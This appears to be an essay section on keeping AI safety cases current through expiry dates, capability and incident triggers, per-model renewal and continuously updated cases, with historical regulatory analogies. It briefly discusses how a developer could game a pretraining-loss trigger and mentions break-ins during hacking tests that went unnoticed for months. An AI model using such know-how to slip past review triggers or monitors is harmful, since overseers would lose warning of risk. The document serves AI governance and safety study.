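The main advantage of an expiry date is that a safety verdict lapses unless someone renews it, so delay hurts the people who want to keep the product on sale. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 asked for further study, but its verdict stayed in force when the study did not happen. If the clearance had expired after five years, the manufacturers would have needed new evidence to keep selling the fuel.

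Regulators can weaken the effect of an expiry date by granting extensions. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the European Commission extended it for a year because the scientific assessment was not ready. That may have been fair to the manufacturers, who did not control the pace of the review. But if every late review leads to an extension, the expiry date provides little protection.

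For an AI safety case, a fixed review date probably works best as a backstop. If reviews happened only on fixed dates, a change made to a model the day after one review would go unexamined until the next, and a review would waste effort if nothing had changed.

### Capability and incident triggers

OpenAI's framework combines a regular review schedule with triggers, which are stated events that start a review. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, and serious incidents.

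OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The second exemption saves work, but people may keep using the older model after its successor appears. The report does not expire if OpenAI decides against an update.

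The framework also requires OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. This is close to what the reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted. The record's value depends on how specific the conditions are. Staff could check a named test score, but a condition such as "the model becomes more capable" would be nearly useless.

An alert threshold has to be low enough that a model crosses it before reaching the dangerous level. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level. That assumption depends on the pace of progress. With tests every six months and a capability that doubles every seven, the threshold would have to be at about 55% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months, it would have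 to be at about 30%. A threshold set for the slower pace could therefore fail to give warning in time, even if the tests were done correctly.

OpenAI has sometimes acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. For example, it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). This approach is sensible when capabilities are hard to measure, and Kinniment and colleagues report that they increasingly are. But the developer loses time whenever the suspicion turns out to be wrong, which creates pressure to interpret unclear results as safe.

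Pachocki proposes a more general trigger based on pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits on this loss and not cross one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such a limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete number.

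A developer could also cheat. If a model never produced the letter Z, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Outside auditors would have to look for subtler versions of this trick. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss also doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore gain a dangerous skill without setting off the trigger.

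Incident triggers don't require predicting capabilities, but somebody has to notice the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins that happened during its hacking tests. A rule based only on incidents would have left the earlier safety argument in place throughout that time.

### Renewal for each model

Requiring a new safety case for each model treats the model as a new product, much as regulators treat a new drug. This works well for inability arguments, since a new model is the most obvious way for a missing capability to appear. It works less well for arguments that rely on safeguards, which can fail at any time between releases.

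The burden of repeating reviews depends on how thorough they are. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months. If the reversal rate were 37% a year, the verdict could be trusted for only seven weeks, which is less time than the review took. Developers would then have to release models less often, pay for larger review teams or reuse much of the previous case.

Reusing a safety case for successive models can let small increases in risk add up. If each model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk after ten such increases could be 63% higher than the original. The 1959 committee on leaded petrol made a similar mistake when it approved a higher dose partly because the available data did not indicate a significant increase in the hazard. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

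Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases into pieces, such as one for pretraining and another for release, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Their objection also applies to renewals that examine only what has changed, since a new tool may look harmless on its own but become dangerous when combined with an older weakness.

### Continuously updated cases

A "dynamic" safety case links its claims to measurements that developers update while the system is in use. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work that calls these measurements safety performance indicators. For example, a safety case might depend on a filter blocking 99% of dangerous requests. If regular checks show that it blocks only 97%, software can flag every claim that depends on the filter, and staff can decide whether to repair the filter or restrict the model.

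The idea is not entirely new, since engineers in other industries are already supposed to keep their safety cases up to date. They do not always do so, and Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 criticism of "safety case shelf-ware", cases that companies write and then ignore. Automatic updates could help prevent this, especially for safeguards whose performance developers can measure daily.

Continuous updating also makes outside review harder, because a reviewer needs a stable version to examine. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved versions so auditors can trace what changed. Someone would still have to decide which changes need a full review and which can wait.

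False alarms are another problem. If staff monitor 50 independent indicators for a safety case and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month is about 39%. Staff may start to ignore the warnings. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but also delay the discovery of real problems.

Some critics reject safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks that writing them makes developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A dynamic case comes closer to that ideal than one written for a release date, but only if developers use its measurements to look for problems as well as to confirm what they already believe.

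Even a well-run dynamic case can track only the harms its writers thought to measure. A manufacturer in 1935 could have monitored every CFC refrigerator for leaks, fires and poisonings, and all the indicators would have stayed reassuring while the gas accumulated in the atmosphere.
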